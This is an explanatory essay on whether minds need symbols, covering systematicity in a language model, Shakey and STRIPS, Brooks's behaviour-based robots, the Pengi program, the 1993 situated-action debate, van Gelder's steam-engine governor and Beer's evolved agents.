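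The evidence covers one model and two very simple rules, and the researchers ran the swaps on only 20 prompts that the model had answered correctly. They found that the early and middle heads carry some information about the particular words, so the variables are not perfectly abstract. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023) sets a stricter standard, under which a system must use the same representation of Jo in "Jo loves Sam" and "Sam loves Jo", and the same representations of the two roles. Llama's heads nearly meet this standard for ABA and ABB.

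*Symbols and grounding in large language models* also notes that networks often tangle concepts together in ways that would fail this test, but sometimes learn concepts that researchers can isolate.

Other studies have found models that pass a test and then fail a slight variation of it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes several that concern false beliefs. In a classic example, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model has to say what the person thinks is inside. Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn, and GPT-3.5 often failed to change its answer. Later work found that many such errors disappear if the question states that people can see through a transparent bag. So the model seems to have lacked knowledge about transparent bags more than an ability to recombine ideas. GPT-3.5 is also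 several models out of date, so its failures are poor evidence about what current models can do.

### Implementation or alternative?

Researchers still disagree about how well the 1988 argument holds up. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) argues that networks still lack human-like systematicity, whereas Queloz thinks the challenge has lost much of its force. Yang and colleagues take their results as evidence that networks don't need built-in symbol processing, but also as support for the older claim that human-like reasoning needs symbol processing of some kind.

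Pylyshyn's theory is compatible with the fact that nobody built variables into Llama. He and Fodor said the theory was neutral about what is innate, so a network that learned to use symbols would fit it. They could then call the network an implementation of a symbol system, which a theory of thinking can leave out, just as an account of Haugeland's chess program can leave out the circuits.

This reply works only if the network carries out the symbolic procedure exactly, or departs from it in ways that have nothing to do with thinking, such as random noise. Llama's variables carry traces of particular words, and Yang and colleagues suggest this may be why language models reason better about some subjects than others. People also reason better about some subjects than others. If an error depends on what the words are about, Pylyshyn can't easily attribute it to the hardware, because by his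 own test a pattern that varies with what a person believes or represents belongs to cognition. A theory with only symbols and rules would leave out such errors.

*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* concludes, in a way McCarthy might have liked, that symbolic systems are a good description of what human thinking achieves, and that networks are an increasingly complete account of how minds and brains approximate it. In *Rate-Coding Bundle Memory*, van Gils, Sommers and colleagues (2026) stay closer to Pylyshyn. They propose that the brain is a network containing a symbolic subsystem, which stores discrete items and combines them freely, while the rest of the network handles shades of meaning.

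The evidence from Llama fits something between these positions. The model's steps look like symbol processing, so the symbolic account describes more than its answers, but only approximately. Pylyshyn was right that systematic thinking requires some way of keeping roles separate from the things that fill them. It doesn't follow that minds literally compute over symbols, because Smolensky's numbers keep the two separate without literal parts, and Llama's attention heads do so imperfectly. Llama also learned to do this without a body, on a task where the words didn't need to mean anything.

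## Shakey, Brooks's robots and the 1993 quarrel over symbols

Llama could follow the pattern ABA whatever the words meant, but a robot that steers by symbols needs them to match its surroundings. The statement "the box is in the next room" will mislead it if no box is there. Some roboticists dealt with this by giving the robot a detailed description of its surroundings and working to keep it true. Others, from the mid-1980s, tried to do without such a description.

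### Shakey fetches a box

Shakey, which the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California developed between 1966 and 1972, had such a description. It was a motorised cart with a television camera, a range finder and bump sensors, named for the way it wobbled. A radio link connected it to a computer that was far too big for it to carry.

In one of the SRI team's examples, Shakey is in room 1 and has to get a box into that room. Its model of the world is a list of statements in a simple logical language:

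- The robot is in room 1.
- Box 1 is in room 2.
- Door 1 connects room 1 and room 2.

Some of these statements come from the camera. A vision program finds lines in the image where the brightness changes sharply and treats them as the edges of walls and boxes. Since the floor is flat, the program can work out how far away a box is from the angle at which the camera looks down at its bottom edge. If the camera is 1.5 metres up and the line of sight slopes down at 20 degrees, the box is 1.5 ÷ tan 20°, or about 4.1 metres, away.

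The planning program, STRIPS, works only on the list and a description of each thing Shakey can do. Each description gives the conditions that must hold before the action, and the statements to delete from the list and add to it afterwards. Before Shakey pushes a box through a door, for example, the robot and the box must both be in the room on the near side. Afterwards both are in the room on the far side.

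STRIPS compares the goal with the list and finds no box in room 1. Pushing box 1 through door 1 would put one there, but the robot would have to start in room 2. So STRIPS searches for an action that would get the robot into room 2 and finds going through door 1. The plan is to go through the door and then push the box back through it. STRIPS assumes that an action changes only what its description mentions, which avoids the "frame problem", the difficulty of stating everything that an action leaves unchanged.

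Shakey is much like Haugeland's domino game with a camera attached. Its planner moves tokens by their form alone, and the plan works if the tokens describe the rooms correctly.

Another program carried out the plan. After each action it looked for the latest step whose conditions now held and continued from there. Shakey could therefore repeat a step that had failed or skip one that had become unnecessary, although people sometimes suggest that it followed its plans blindly.

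Shakey's main weaknesses were that it was slow and needed specially prepared surroundings. Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson, who wrote STRIPS, reported planning times of a minute or two for problems of about this size, but seeing and moving took much longer. The roboticist Hans Moravec recalled that even on a very good day, Shakey took hours to make and carry out a plan. Its rooms contained little except large blocks and wedges. The team painted these so that neighbouring faces differed in colour, and controlled the lighting so that the edges stood out. The vision program could not describe an object such as a coat dropped on the floor.

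### Layers instead of a model

Some of this was due to slow computers, but Rodney Brooks, an Australian roboticist at MIT, thought the design was also to blame. In a robot like Shakey, everything the robot does depends on its model of the room, so it can't act sensibly until the vision program has finished and the model is correct.

In 1986 Brooks described a different design, the subsumption architecture. He divided the robot into layers, each of which connects sensors to motors and produces a complete behaviour. The engineer builds the bottom layer, tests it until it works, and then adds another without changing the first. Higher layers can block or replace signals in lower ones.

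The bottom layer of Brooks's first robot avoids obstacles. A ring of twelve sonars measures the distance to surrounding objects once a second. One small process stops the robot if something is dead ahead. Another treats every object as pushing the robot away, and adds up the pushes. Suppose the push weakens with the square of the distance, and there is a wall 1 metre ahead and a chair 2 metres to the left. The wall pushes the robot backwards with a strength of 1, and the chair pushes it to the right with a strength of 1/4. The robot therefore moves backwards, about 14 degrees towards its right. It will also retreat from a person who walks up to it, although nothing in it represents people.

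The next layer makes the robot wander. Every ten seconds or so, this layer picks a random direction, combines it with the push from the obstacles, and sends the result to the motors in place of the bottom layer's command. The process that stops the robot keeps running, so the wandering layer needs no collision checks of its own.

The third layer explores. When the robot isn't busy, this layer looks for a distant open space, stops the robot from wandering while it looks, and then sends the robot there. The lower layers may push the robot off course on the way, so a process in the third layer measures how far the robot has travelled and corrects the heading.

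That process is a problem for the claim that these robots have no representations. Its state stands for the distance and direction still to go, which is why it can guide the robot. Brooks replied that one could say at most that one process passes a number to another. But a number that gives the distance to the goal, and that the robot uses for that purpose, is a representation on most definitions. Brooks had a better case that the robots did without symbols, because adding up pushes or correcting a heading is arithmetic on quantities, which an analogue circuit could do with voltages and no tokens.

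Later robots from Brooks's laboratory did more with the same approach. Herbert, which Jonathan Connell built in the late 1980s, wandered through offices collecting empty drink cans. It used a laser scanner to help find can-shaped objects, then drove up to them. The arm started reaching when the wheels stopped turning, without any signal that the robot had arrived, and the hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. If someone put a can in the hand, Herbert gripped it and carried it off as if it had found the can itself, because no part of the robot relied on the steps happening in a set order.

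Genghis, a six-legged robot that weighed about a kilogram, walked using 57 small processes. One of them made the legs lift in turn, and a reflex swung each lifted leg forward. Another process added up how far forward all six legs were. If the total wasn't zero, it moved the legs on the ground back a little, which pushed the body ahead. Genghis could climb over rough ground without a description of the ground or of its body's path across it.

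### The world as its own model

Brooks gave the argument behind these machines in "Intelligence without Representation", published in *Artificial Intelligence* in 1991. He thought researchers had been doing the hard part of intelligence themselves. When they asked a program how a hungry person could reach bananas hanging from the ceiling, they told it that there was a chair and that a person can stand on a chair. They had already left out details they judged irrelevant, such as the chair's colour and the pattern on the curtains. People and animals have to work out for themselves what matters in a scene.

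Brooks also appealed to evolution. Life began more than three billion years ago, insects appeared about 450 million years ago, and writing is only about 5,000 years old. He inferred that moving about and sensing the world well enough to survive is the difficult part, and that reasoning is fairly simple once a creature can do that. This is weak evidence, because the time evolution took to produce an ability isn't a measure of how hard it is to engineer. Reasoning may have appeared late only because few animals had a use for it.

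Brooks's main positive claim was that a robot can use the world as its own model. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) argues that the world is always up to date and contains every detail, so the robot has to sense it properly and often enough. Shakey had to store a box's location, which could become wrong if someone moved the box, whereas Herbert could simply look. This works well when what the robot needs to know is in view, which raises the question of how often that is true.

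### Earwigs and people

David Kirsh, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, took up that question in the same issue of the journal, in a reply called "Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?" He agreed that a creature can do a startling amount without concepts if its senses pick out the right features of its surroundings. But he didn't think that anyone could get from an earwig to a person by adding more layers of the same kind. Some activities depend on things that the creature can't perceive from where it is:

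- dealing with other people, whose behaviour one has to predict
- taking precautions against something that hasn't happened yet
- following a new recipe, or advice from somebody who isn't looking at the same scene
- solving problems, such as how much paper a parcel needs or how to make room in the fridge for a large pot
- talking, making music and other activities that nothing in the surroundings prompts

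Kirsh argued that some kinds of perception, learning and control require concepts, and that concepts make others much easier. A concept allows a creature to treat things that look different as the same, and to apply what it knows about them in a new situation. Suppose somebody says there is a wasp in a can. Anyone who understands the warning will leave the can alone, even though it looks the same as before, but Herbert will still pick it up because it cannot understand the warning.

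Vera and Simon (1993) pointed out in *Situated Action* that a chimpanzee that has seen someone hide food in a familiar area will take the most direct route back to it, whatever path the person took to hide it. The chimpanzee can't see the food and hasn't walked the route before, so the world in front of it can't be its only model.

Kirsh's examples are good evidence that creatures need representations of absent things, but weaker evidence that those representations must be symbols. Maja Matarić, in Brooks's own laboratory, built a robot called Toto that followed walls and stored the landmarks it met. Each landmark had its own small process, linked to those of neighbouring landmarks. When someone chose a destination, a signal spread from that landmark through the network, and the robot went in the direction the signal came from. Toto could therefore use its map to head for a place it couldn't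 see, with no central planner and no statements in logic. Kirsh's examples of recipes and advice are harder to handle this way because they come in words.

Whether intelligence needs a body is another separate question. Kirsh's companion article, *Foundations of artificial intelligence* (1991), distinguished the issue of whether intelligence rests on concepts from the issue of whether cognitive skills are disembodied. The robot Toto, for example, needed both a map and wheels.

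### What became of the programme

Brooks hoped to reach insect-level intelligence by 1990, and Vera and Simon noted in 1993 that nobody had reported success. That year he skipped several stages and started on a humanoid. Cog had a head with cameras, a torso and two arms, and the team hoped it would acquire abilities by interacting with people and objects, much as an infant does. It learned to reach for things it was looking at, and could turn a crank and play with a Slinky, using circuits that adjusted their rhythm to the feel of the object. When the project ended in 2003, Cog had made little progress towards conversation or planning. This doesn't prove that layers can't lead to these abilities, but the project gave no sign of how they would.

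Brooks's approach worked better for cleaning floors. In 1990 he co-founded iRobot, which launched the Roomba vacuum cleaner in 2002. The first model had no map. It spiralled outwards, followed walls and changed direction when it hit something, and with enough time it covered most of a room. In 2015 iRobot brought out a model that built a map with a camera, so it could clean in straight rows and, after recharging, return to where it had stopped. A robot can avoid a table leg by sensing it, but sensing the floor beneath it is not enough to work out which rooms it has already cleaned.

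### A penguin that never plans

Brooks's robots had modest goals. Philip Agre and David Chapman, graduate students at the same laboratory, wanted to show that a program could pursue goals in a busy, hostile setting without planning how to reach them. *Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987) describes a program that plays the video game Pengo.

Agre's doctoral thesis, *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life* (1988), describes the game. The player controls a penguin in a maze of ice cubes, and bees chase the penguin. A bee can kill the penguin by stinging it or kicking an ice cube at it, but the penguin can kill bees only by kicking cubes at them. Bees change direction partly at random, so a plan to sneak behind a certain cube and kick it at a certain bee usually fails, because the bee flies off or another bee kicks the cube away first.

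An ordinary planning program would give every object a name, such as BEE-34, and keep a record of its location. Pengi keeps no such record. Its visual system can put markers on things on the screen and carry out simple operations, such as following a line from a marker to the first thing in the way. Its central system, a network of logic gates with no memory, chooses which visual operations to run and how to move the joystick, using only its current inputs.

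The gates respond to conditions such as "the bee I am attacking is running away from me". Agre called this deictic representation, after the linguists' term for words like "this" and "here", which refer to different things depending on who uses them and where. If Pengi switches to another bee, that one becomes "the bee I am attacking", and the same gates respond to it. A program that gave each bee a name would need a general rule about bees and a way to apply it to BEE-34 and then to BEE-35.

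Pengi's best trick takes two kicks. If no cube is in line with a bee, Pengi can kick one so that it slides into another cube and stops in line with the bee. Pengi then goes behind the first cube and kicks it at the bee. To check that this will work, the visual system starts at a marker on the first cube, follows the path the cube would take, and marks whatever the cube would hit.

To an observer this looks like a plan with two steps, but Pengi stores neither step. It makes the second kick because a cube is now in line with a bee, and it would do so however the cube had got there. If another bee comes too close after the first kick, Pengi runs away, then makes the second kick later if the chance is still there.

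Agre reported that Pengi won occasionally and played slightly better than he did, but less subtly than Chapman, who was an expert. He also pointed out that Pengi always sees the whole board. Agre and Chapman had foreseen the two-kick trick and built it into the circuits, so Pengi shows that a player can use the trick without a plan, but not how a player would discover it.

Chapman later tried the same method on a typical planning problem, stacking lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". To check whether a block is free to move, his program puts one marker on it and moves a second to the top block in the stack. If both markers are on the same block, that block is free. Otherwise the program removes the top block and checks again. In *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989), Chapman concluded that plans are not necessary for activity and not always useful in it.

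### Vera and Simon's broad definition

By the early 1990s people called work like this "situated action". The label also covered studies of people, above all by Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman (1985) criticised the view that plans prescribe actions down to any level of detail. Her best-known example is a canoeist who plans a route down some rapids. Once in the water, she wrote, the canoeist abandons the plan and relies on skill. The plan's purpose was to get the canoeist into a good position to use that skill.

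Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon, of Carnegie Mellon University, argued that none of this threatened the symbolic theory. They thought Suchman's idea of plans was too narrow, because a good plan includes ways of recovering from mistakes. A canoeist who swerves to avoid a rock will then try to return to the planned route. They also made a point familiar from the dispute with Dreyfus, that our being unaware of a process is no evidence of whether it uses symbols.

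Their most persuasive argument was a program for the Tower of Hanoi. This puzzle has three pegs, A, B and C, and a stack of disks on A that get smaller towards the top. The player has to move the stack to C, one disk at a time, without putting a disk on a smaller one. One method is to keep a list of goals in memory. Moving three disks to C requires first moving the top two to B, which requires first moving the top one to C.

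Vera and Simon described a program that keeps no such list. It finds the largest disk that isn't yet on C. If other disks block the move, it tries to move the largest of them to the remaining peg, and continues like this until a move is possible. It makes that move and looks at the puzzle again. With three disks, it moves the small one to C and the middle one to B. The small disk now blocks the large one's way to C, so the program moves the small disk to B and the large one to C. Three more moves finish the puzzle. If somebody shifts a disk halfway through, the program carries on from the new position, which the program with the list could not do.

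This shows that a program made of explicit symbols and rules can rely on its surroundings as much as Pengi does. People often start with something like the looking strategy and tend to switch to the list of goals as they improve. Dreyfus had described skill as developing in the other direction, from rules to fluent response.

Vera and Simon also argued that Brooks's robots and Pengi were symbol systems. They defined a symbol as any pattern that designates something, in Newell and Simon's sense, and that a system can compare with other patterns. Brooks's robots turn sonar readings into signals that stand for obstacles and use other signals to stand for turns, so Vera and Simon called them "orthodox symbol systems". They counted Pengi's "bee I am attacking" as a symbol because it designates a bee. Agre and Chapman had denied that such terms were symbols in the usual sense, because they aren't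 variables that the program ties to particular objects. Vera and Simon answered that by this reasoning "she" and "that bee" wouldn't be symbols either.

They applied the definition so widely that a nerve impulse in a wired-in reflex could be a symbol, and the information in DNA was symbolic too. They also treated Gibson's affordances as symbols in the head, because the retinal image doesn't itself contain a curving road, and perceiving one from it takes elaborate processing. They concluded that situated action wasn't a new approach to cognition. In the same year, Maes (1993), in *Behavior-Based Artificial Intelligence*, was trying to define Brooks's kind of work as a new approach.

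### The replies

*Cognitive Science* published Vera and Simon's article with several responses. Agre complained that "just about anything can seem 'symbolic' if you look at it right" (quoted in LibreTexts' *Symbols and Situations*). He had made almost the same point about plans in his thesis, saying that people could describe any human activity as planning if they ignored enough of it.

William Clancey, of the Institute for Research on Learning in California, accused Vera and Simon of a category error. Clancey (1993) distinguished symbols that a person uses, such as a drawing or a written recipe, from symbols that a scientist finds when describing a system from outside. A biologist can read DNA as a code, but an animal doesn't interpret its own DNA. Similarly, a scientist can describe a driver by the rule "if the road curves left, turn left" without that rule being the mechanism in the driver's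 brain. Clancey accepted symbolic models as descriptions of behaviour, but objected that Vera and Simon's broad definition put vending machines, cats and people in one class, so it didn't help anyone build a better robot.

In *Situated cognition*, the philosopher Peter Slezak thought that Vera and Simon had rebutted many of their opponents' claims but had missed an important reading of them. He also thought the whole debate depended on old puzzles from philosophy and psychology.

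Greeno and Moore (1993), in *Situativity and Symbols*, used the word "symbol" only for something that a person interprets as representing something else. A road sign is a symbol in this sense, but seeing that the road bends needn't involve one. Vera and Simon had treated situated action as a special kind of symbol processing. Greeno and Moore reversed this, treating thinking in general as an interaction between people and their surroundings, and symbol use as one form of it.

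Suchman (1993), in *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action*, replied on behalf of researchers who study people. Her earlier work had asked how a plan relates to what someone actually does, and proving that the plan consists of symbols doesn't answer that question. The canoeist's plan could be entirely symbolic and still leave most of the paddling undetermined.

### Does the definition win the argument?

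Vera and Simon were right that Pengi has representations, a point the slogans of the time obscured. A marker on a bee stands for the bee and guides what the penguin does, much as Pylyshyn's visual indexes stand for moving crosses. Agre didn't dispute this, since he offered deictic representation as a theory of representation.

Pengi may contain symbols by the broad definition, but it is not a symbol system as Vera and Simon themselves describe one. They ended by restating the hypothesis that intelligence requires a system that can build complex structures out of patterns, store them in memory and modify them. Pengi's central system stores nothing, and its terms have no parts. Agre pointed out that nothing in "the cup I am drinking from is empty" marks it as being about the same cup as "the cup I am drinking from is within reach". We see the shared words, but in the machine they are two unrelated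 signals. LibreTexts reports a related objection by Andrew Wells, who noted that Newell and Simon's symbol systems are universal machines, able to carry out any computation, and that Brooks's robots are not.

If Vera and Simon dropped the requirement of stored structures and counted anything with designating patterns as a symbol system, any creature whose nerves respond to its surroundings would have symbols. No discovery about brains could then count against the claim that symbols are necessary for intelligence, but the claim would no longer explain anything about how intelligence works. The claim that symbols are sufficient, meaning that every large enough symbol system can be made generally intelligent, would become very hard to believe. A circuit with no memory would count as a symbol system, and making it larger wouldn't help it remember what somebody said a minute ago.

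The broad definition also undermines the best argument for symbols, that they explain why thought is systematic. Pengi's signals have no parts, like the nodes Fodor and Pylyshyn had criticised, so a designer could wire in "the bee is closer to the cube than I am" and leave out "I am closer to the cube than the bee is". If systems like Pengi also count as symbolic, then having symbols doesn't explain systematic thought, and some narrower property must.

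Vera and Simon's own example of a successful robot shows why the narrower meaning of "symbol" was useful. Navlab, a driverless vehicle at Carnegie Mellon, had driven a half-mile suburban course with three intersections at 8 to 10 miles per hour, and later exceeded 40 on a public highway. In one version, a neural network steered after training on camera images paired with a human driver's movements. It followed roads well but couldn't decide to turn left to reach a destination, so at such points a program with a map and a planned route took over. The engineers described this as adding symbolic knowledge to a network that lacked it. This is evidence that some tasks require more than quick responses, and it fits Kirsh's view of where the limit lies. Vera and Simon, however, said in a footnote that they believed the network was symbolic too, and didn't argue the point. If it was, the vehicle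 had symbols before it was given the map, so a lack of symbols can't explain why it needed one.

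## The steam-engine governor: van Gelder's model of a mind without computation

If any signal that stands for something is a symbol, as Vera and Simon held, it is hard to imagine a mind that doesn't work by symbols. In 1995 the Australian philosopher Tim van Gelder, who had earned his doctorate at Pittsburgh while Haugeland taught there, proposed an alternative based on the steam-engine governor. "What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?" compares two devices for keeping an engine at a steady speed. The first measures and calculates, while the second has no symbols and, van Gelder argued, no representations either.

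### Two ways to steady an engine

The engine in a cotton mill should run at a constant speed, but it speeds up when workers disconnect machines and slows down when the fire burns low. To correct this, someone or something must keep adjusting a valve in the steam pipe by the right amount.

Van Gelder described how a designer with a computer might do it:

1. Measure the speed of the engine's flywheel.
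2. Compare it with the desired speed.
3. If they match, go back to step 1. If not, measure the steam pressure, calculate how much it has to change, and work out how far to turn the valve.
4. Turn the valve and go back to step 1.

This device works the way minds do according to the symbolic theory. It has tokens that stand for the speed and the pressure, and it transforms them by rules in a fixed order. We can describe each part's job separately, as we can with the parts of Haugeland's chess program.

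James Watt solved the problem in 1788 without calculation. In his governor, the engine turns a vertical spindle. Two arms hang from hinges on the spindle, each with a metal ball at the end. The arms swing outwards and upwards as the spindle turns faster, and a linkage closes the valve as they rise. If the engine speeds up, less steam gets through and the engine slows again. If it slows too much, the arms drop and the valve opens.

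### The balance of the arms

Let θ be the angle between each arm and the vertical, l the length of the arm, g the acceleration due to gravity, and Ω the rate at which the spindle turns, in radians per second. Gears fix the ratio between Ω and the engine's speed. In the simplified model that van Gelder used,

d²θ/dt² = Ω² sin θ cos θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt.

The left side is the arms' angular acceleration. The right side adds up three influences on it:

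- Ω² sin θ cos θ is the effect of the spinning, which throws the arms outwards. It becomes four times as strong when the rate doubles.
- (g/l) sin θ is the effect of gravity, which pulls the arms back down.
- r dθ/dt is friction, which opposes any movement of the arms. The constant r is larger for stiffer hinges.

Without friction, the arms would keep swinging past their resting angle, and the valve would keep opening and closing. Some nineteenth-century governors had a fault like this, which engineers called hunting. In 1868 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell published an analysis of when a governor settles down.

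The arms can stay at an angle only if the effects of spinning and gravity cancel, which happens when

cos θ = g/(lΩ²).

If the arms are half a metre long and the spindle turns at 6 radians per second, a little under one turn a second, the cosine is 9.8/(0.5 × 36), or 0.544, so the angle is about 57 degrees. At 7 radians per second the cosine is 0.4 and the angle is about 66 degrees. Below about 4.4 radians per second the formula gives a cosine greater than 1, which is impossible, and the arms hang straight down.

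Suppose the spindle is turning at 6 radians per second when several machines stop and the rate quickly climbs to 7. The arms are still near 57 degrees. At that angle the effect of spinning is now 22.4 and that of gravity is 16.4, so the arms start to rise. They would settle at 66 degrees if the rate stayed at 7. But as they rise they close the valve, the engine slows, and the angle at which they would settle falls.

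At every moment, the engine's speed affects how the arms move, and the angle of the arms affects how the engine's speed changes. Van Gelder called this coupling. He thought explaining it required dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of quantities that change together over time, and that a list of steps would be the wrong kind of explanation.

Watt's governor doesn't do quite the same job as the computational one. If the machines stay off, the engine needs less steam, so the valve has to stay further closed. That requires the arms to stay higher, so the engine has to run slightly faster than before. If raising the arms by one degree is enough, the spindle settles at 6.08 radians per second instead of 6. The computational governor could bring the engine back to exactly the desired speed because it stores that speed as a number. Nothing in Watt's governor stores it, and the engine's usual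 speed depends on the arms, the gears and how the linkage meets the valve.

### Does the angle stand for the speed?

Van Gelder argued that Watt's governor doesn't compute in the sense that matters for the symbolic theory, which is transforming representations step by step. The governor has no separate steps, and van Gelder thought it had no representations.

Van Gelder rejected the obvious objection that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed. He replied that we can explain everything the governor does without mentioning representation. He also pointed out that the angle matches the speed only when the arms have settled. In the example above, the spindle is turning at 7 radians per second while the arms are at the angle that corresponds to 6. His main reason was that "standing for" is too simple a relation to describe two things that continuously affect each other.

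The mismatch is a weak argument against representation. A thermometer just moved from a fridge to a warm kitchen shows the wrong temperature for a minute, but it still represents temperature. The computational governor also uses slightly outdated measurements.

In *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), the philosopher William Bechtel argued that dynamicists, who explain minds as van Gelder does, were wrong to think they could do without inner states that stand in for things outside. On his account, the angle of the governor's arms stands for the engine's speed, and the linkage uses it that way when it sets the valve. This seems right as an account of why the device works. If the angle didn't depend on the speed, connecting the arms to the valve would be pointless, and an engineer would need to know this to understand what the arms are for.

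Bechtel also distinguished what a representation stands for from its format, and this distinction limits how much his reply supports Pylyshyn. The arm angle varies continuously, has no parts and doesn't combine with other tokens. So even if Bechtel is right that the angle represents the engine's speed, the governor doesn't use symbols.

However, many simple devices fit descriptions of this kind. By the same reasoning, the float in a toilet cistern represents the water level, because it rises with the water and shuts a valve. Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, went further and described Watt's governor as a device that predicts what the engine will do and acts to reduce its prediction errors. They saw this as a warning, because if almost any system fits such a description, the predictions may be only in the observer's description and not in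 the system. Clancey had made a similar complaint about Vera and Simon's symbols.

Clark (1998), in *Embodiment and the Philosophy of Mind*, distinguished weak from strong stand-ins. An inner state is a weak stand-in if it carries information about something and the system uses it to control behaviour. A strong stand-in can also control suitable behaviour when the thing it stands for is absent or doesn't exist. The governor's arms are a weak stand-in because they respond only to the spindle's current speed. If the belt that drives the spindle breaks, the arms drop, the valve opens fully and the engine runs out of control.

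The angle of the governor's arms just about counts as a representation in the sense used so far, so the governor is a very good example of control without symbols but a poor one of control without representations.

### From engines to fingers

Van Gelder used the governor, which he didn't think had a mind, to introduce his dynamical hypothesis, that people and other animals are dynamical systems and that cognitive science should explain them as such. He meant, roughly, systems in which the distances between states affect what happens next. Moving the governor's arms by one degree has a slightly different effect from moving them by two, whereas under the rules of chess a pawn on the wrong square isn't "nearly" in the right place.

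One of his examples concerned people wagging their forefingers. At a slow pace, people can easily move the two fingers as mirror images or in parallel, like windscreen wipers. If they start in parallel and speed up, their fingers slip into the mirror pattern. When they slow down again, they tend to stay in it.

Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz described this in 1985 with an equation for φ, how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle:

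dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ.

Here φ is 0 in the mirror pattern and 180 degrees in the parallel one, and b becomes smaller relative to a as the fingers speed up. A pattern is stable if small errors in φ shrink. Near the mirror pattern, an error changes at a rate of −(a + 4b) times its size, so it always shrinks. Near the parallel pattern, the rate is (a − 4b) times its size, so the error shrinks only while b is more than a quarter of a. Once b falls below that, any small error grows until the fingers reach the mirror pattern. Slowing down makes the parallel pattern stable again, but the fingers stay in the mirror pattern because it is stable too.

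The equation also implies that errors die away more slowly as the switch approaches, so the fingers should wobble more just beforehand. Kelso and his colleagues later found this increase. A symbolic theory could explain the switch by a stored instruction to change patterns at a certain speed, but that instruction would give no reason to expect the wobble.

Still, the equation has no terms for muscles or neurons, and a defender of symbols could say that finger-wagging depends on processes below the level of thought. Zednik (2011) notes that researchers often use the mathematics of dynamical systems to describe laws and sometimes mechanisms. The finger equation describes a law, since it gives the conditions under which a pattern lasts but doesn't specify what in the body produces it.

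### Thinking about what isn't there

Clark objected mainly to van Gelder's choice of examples. A ballroom dancer or a windsurfer, like the governor, responds to something that is present the whole time, but a major reason for believing in inner representations was that people can deal with things that aren't present.

He and Josefa Toribio had made this point in their 1994 article "Doing Without Representing?", where they called some problems "representation-hungry". Some of these concern things that are absent, imaginary or merely possible. Clark's examples include planning next year's holiday and counting the windows of a house you used to live in. Others concern things that are present but share no physical feature. Someone asked to collect everything valuable in a room might pick up a ring, a stamp and a signed football, and the light reflected from all three shares no simple pattern.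 Fodor and Pylyshyn had made much the same point against Gibson, and Kirsh had cited absent things in arguing against Brooks.

Van Gelder could reply that such thinking is rare, and that most of what intelligent creatures do is more like dancing. Clark accepted that coping with the immediate surroundings came first, in evolution and in childhood, but he didn't think this made thinking about absent things marginal.

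He also thought that the two were connected, and his evidence came from the bodily skill of reaching. The signals people use to track the arm's position take between 200 and 500 milliseconds to have an effect, yet people seem to correct the arm's path within 70 milliseconds. Clark, following the philosopher Rick Grush, suggested that the brain contains an emulator, a circuit that receives a copy of the command to the muscles and predicts the signals the arm will send back. Chemical plants use the same method when their sensors are slow. If the circuit can also run while the arm is still, it could produce the movements people imagine when they rehearse a sport in their heads, which improves their performance.

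An emulator would be a strong stand-in inside the kind of skill that van Gelder's argument was about. The timing evidence isn't conclusive, since springy muscles can correct small errors without waiting for a signal. But it means a dynamicist can't assume that a fast, fluent skill involves no inner model.

Clark noted that van Gelder claimed only that minds might lack representations, not that he had proved they do. Van Gelder also claimed that any representations minds have might be quite unlike symbols. A representation might, for example, be a path that the brain's activity follows over time.

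### Beer's falling objects

Randall Beer, a computer scientist at Indiana University, studied the question with simulated creatures simple enough to analyse completely. One agent, which he described in 2003, moves left and right along the bottom of a two-dimensional world while objects fall towards it. It has to catch circles and avoid diamonds. Seven rays detect how far away the objects are, and a small network of neurons turns these readings into movement.

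Beer started with networks whose connections had random strengths, scored each on how well it distinguished the shapes, and bred new ones from the best with small random changes. He repeated this over many generations, without specifying how the agent should tell the shapes apart. A successful agent moves until it is underneath the object, shifts from side to side to scan it, and then stays under a circle or veers away from a diamond.

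The agent's body clearly matters, because its movement produces the sensor changes it uses to tell the shapes apart. Beer explained the behaviour by describing how the network, body and object influence one another, without looking for a neuron that stands for "circle". Zednik counts this as a dynamical explanation that does describe a mechanism. But the object is in view throughout, so by Clark's standard the task isn't representation-hungry.

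Two later studies gave such agents tasks that required memory. In 2007 Phanit Phattanasri, Hillel Chiel and Beer evolved agents that smell food before it arrives and have to open their mouths only for the edible kind. Either of two smells can go with edible food, and the pairing changes without warning, so an agent has to find out by eating. The simplest successful agents had three neurons.

The researchers plotted the activity of the three neurons as a point in space and marked its position just after each smell and each good or bad result. The marks fell into a few clusters. Treating each cluster as a single state gave them a finite state machine, a device with a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows each input. The machine has two loops, one for each arrangement of smells and foods. The agent stays in one loop while its meals are good and switches to the other after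 a bad one.

Activity in the agent's three neurons changes smoothly, as the voltages in a computer chip do, yet the agent succeeds because the network behaves much like a machine with separate states. This is awkward for anyone who thinks that a system must be either dynamical or computational. It doesn't follow that the agent has symbols in the sense Fodor and Pylyshyn needed. Its states have no parts that the network could recombine, so they wouldn't explain systematic thought.

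### Two explanations of one agent

Beer and Paul Williams (2015) then explained one agent in two ways. The agent sees an object fall, the cue, and then a second one, the probe. It must catch or avoid the probe, depending on whether the probe is larger or smaller than the cue. The cue is gone by then, so the agent must have retained something about the cue's size.

One explanation used information theory, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Suppose the cue has eight equally likely sizes. Identifying its size takes three yes-or-no questions, or three bits. If a neuron's activity narrows the possibilities to two, one question is left, so the neuron carries two bits about the cue. Beer and Williams measured this information moment by moment, which let them follow information about the sizes of the two objects through the network until it combined into a decision.

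The other explanation was dynamical. At each moment, the input from the sensors determines which state or states the network can move toward. Early in the probe's fall there is only one such state, whatever the size of the cue. As the probe gets closer, that state gives way to two, one that leads to catching the probe and one that leads to avoiding it, and the network moves toward one of them.

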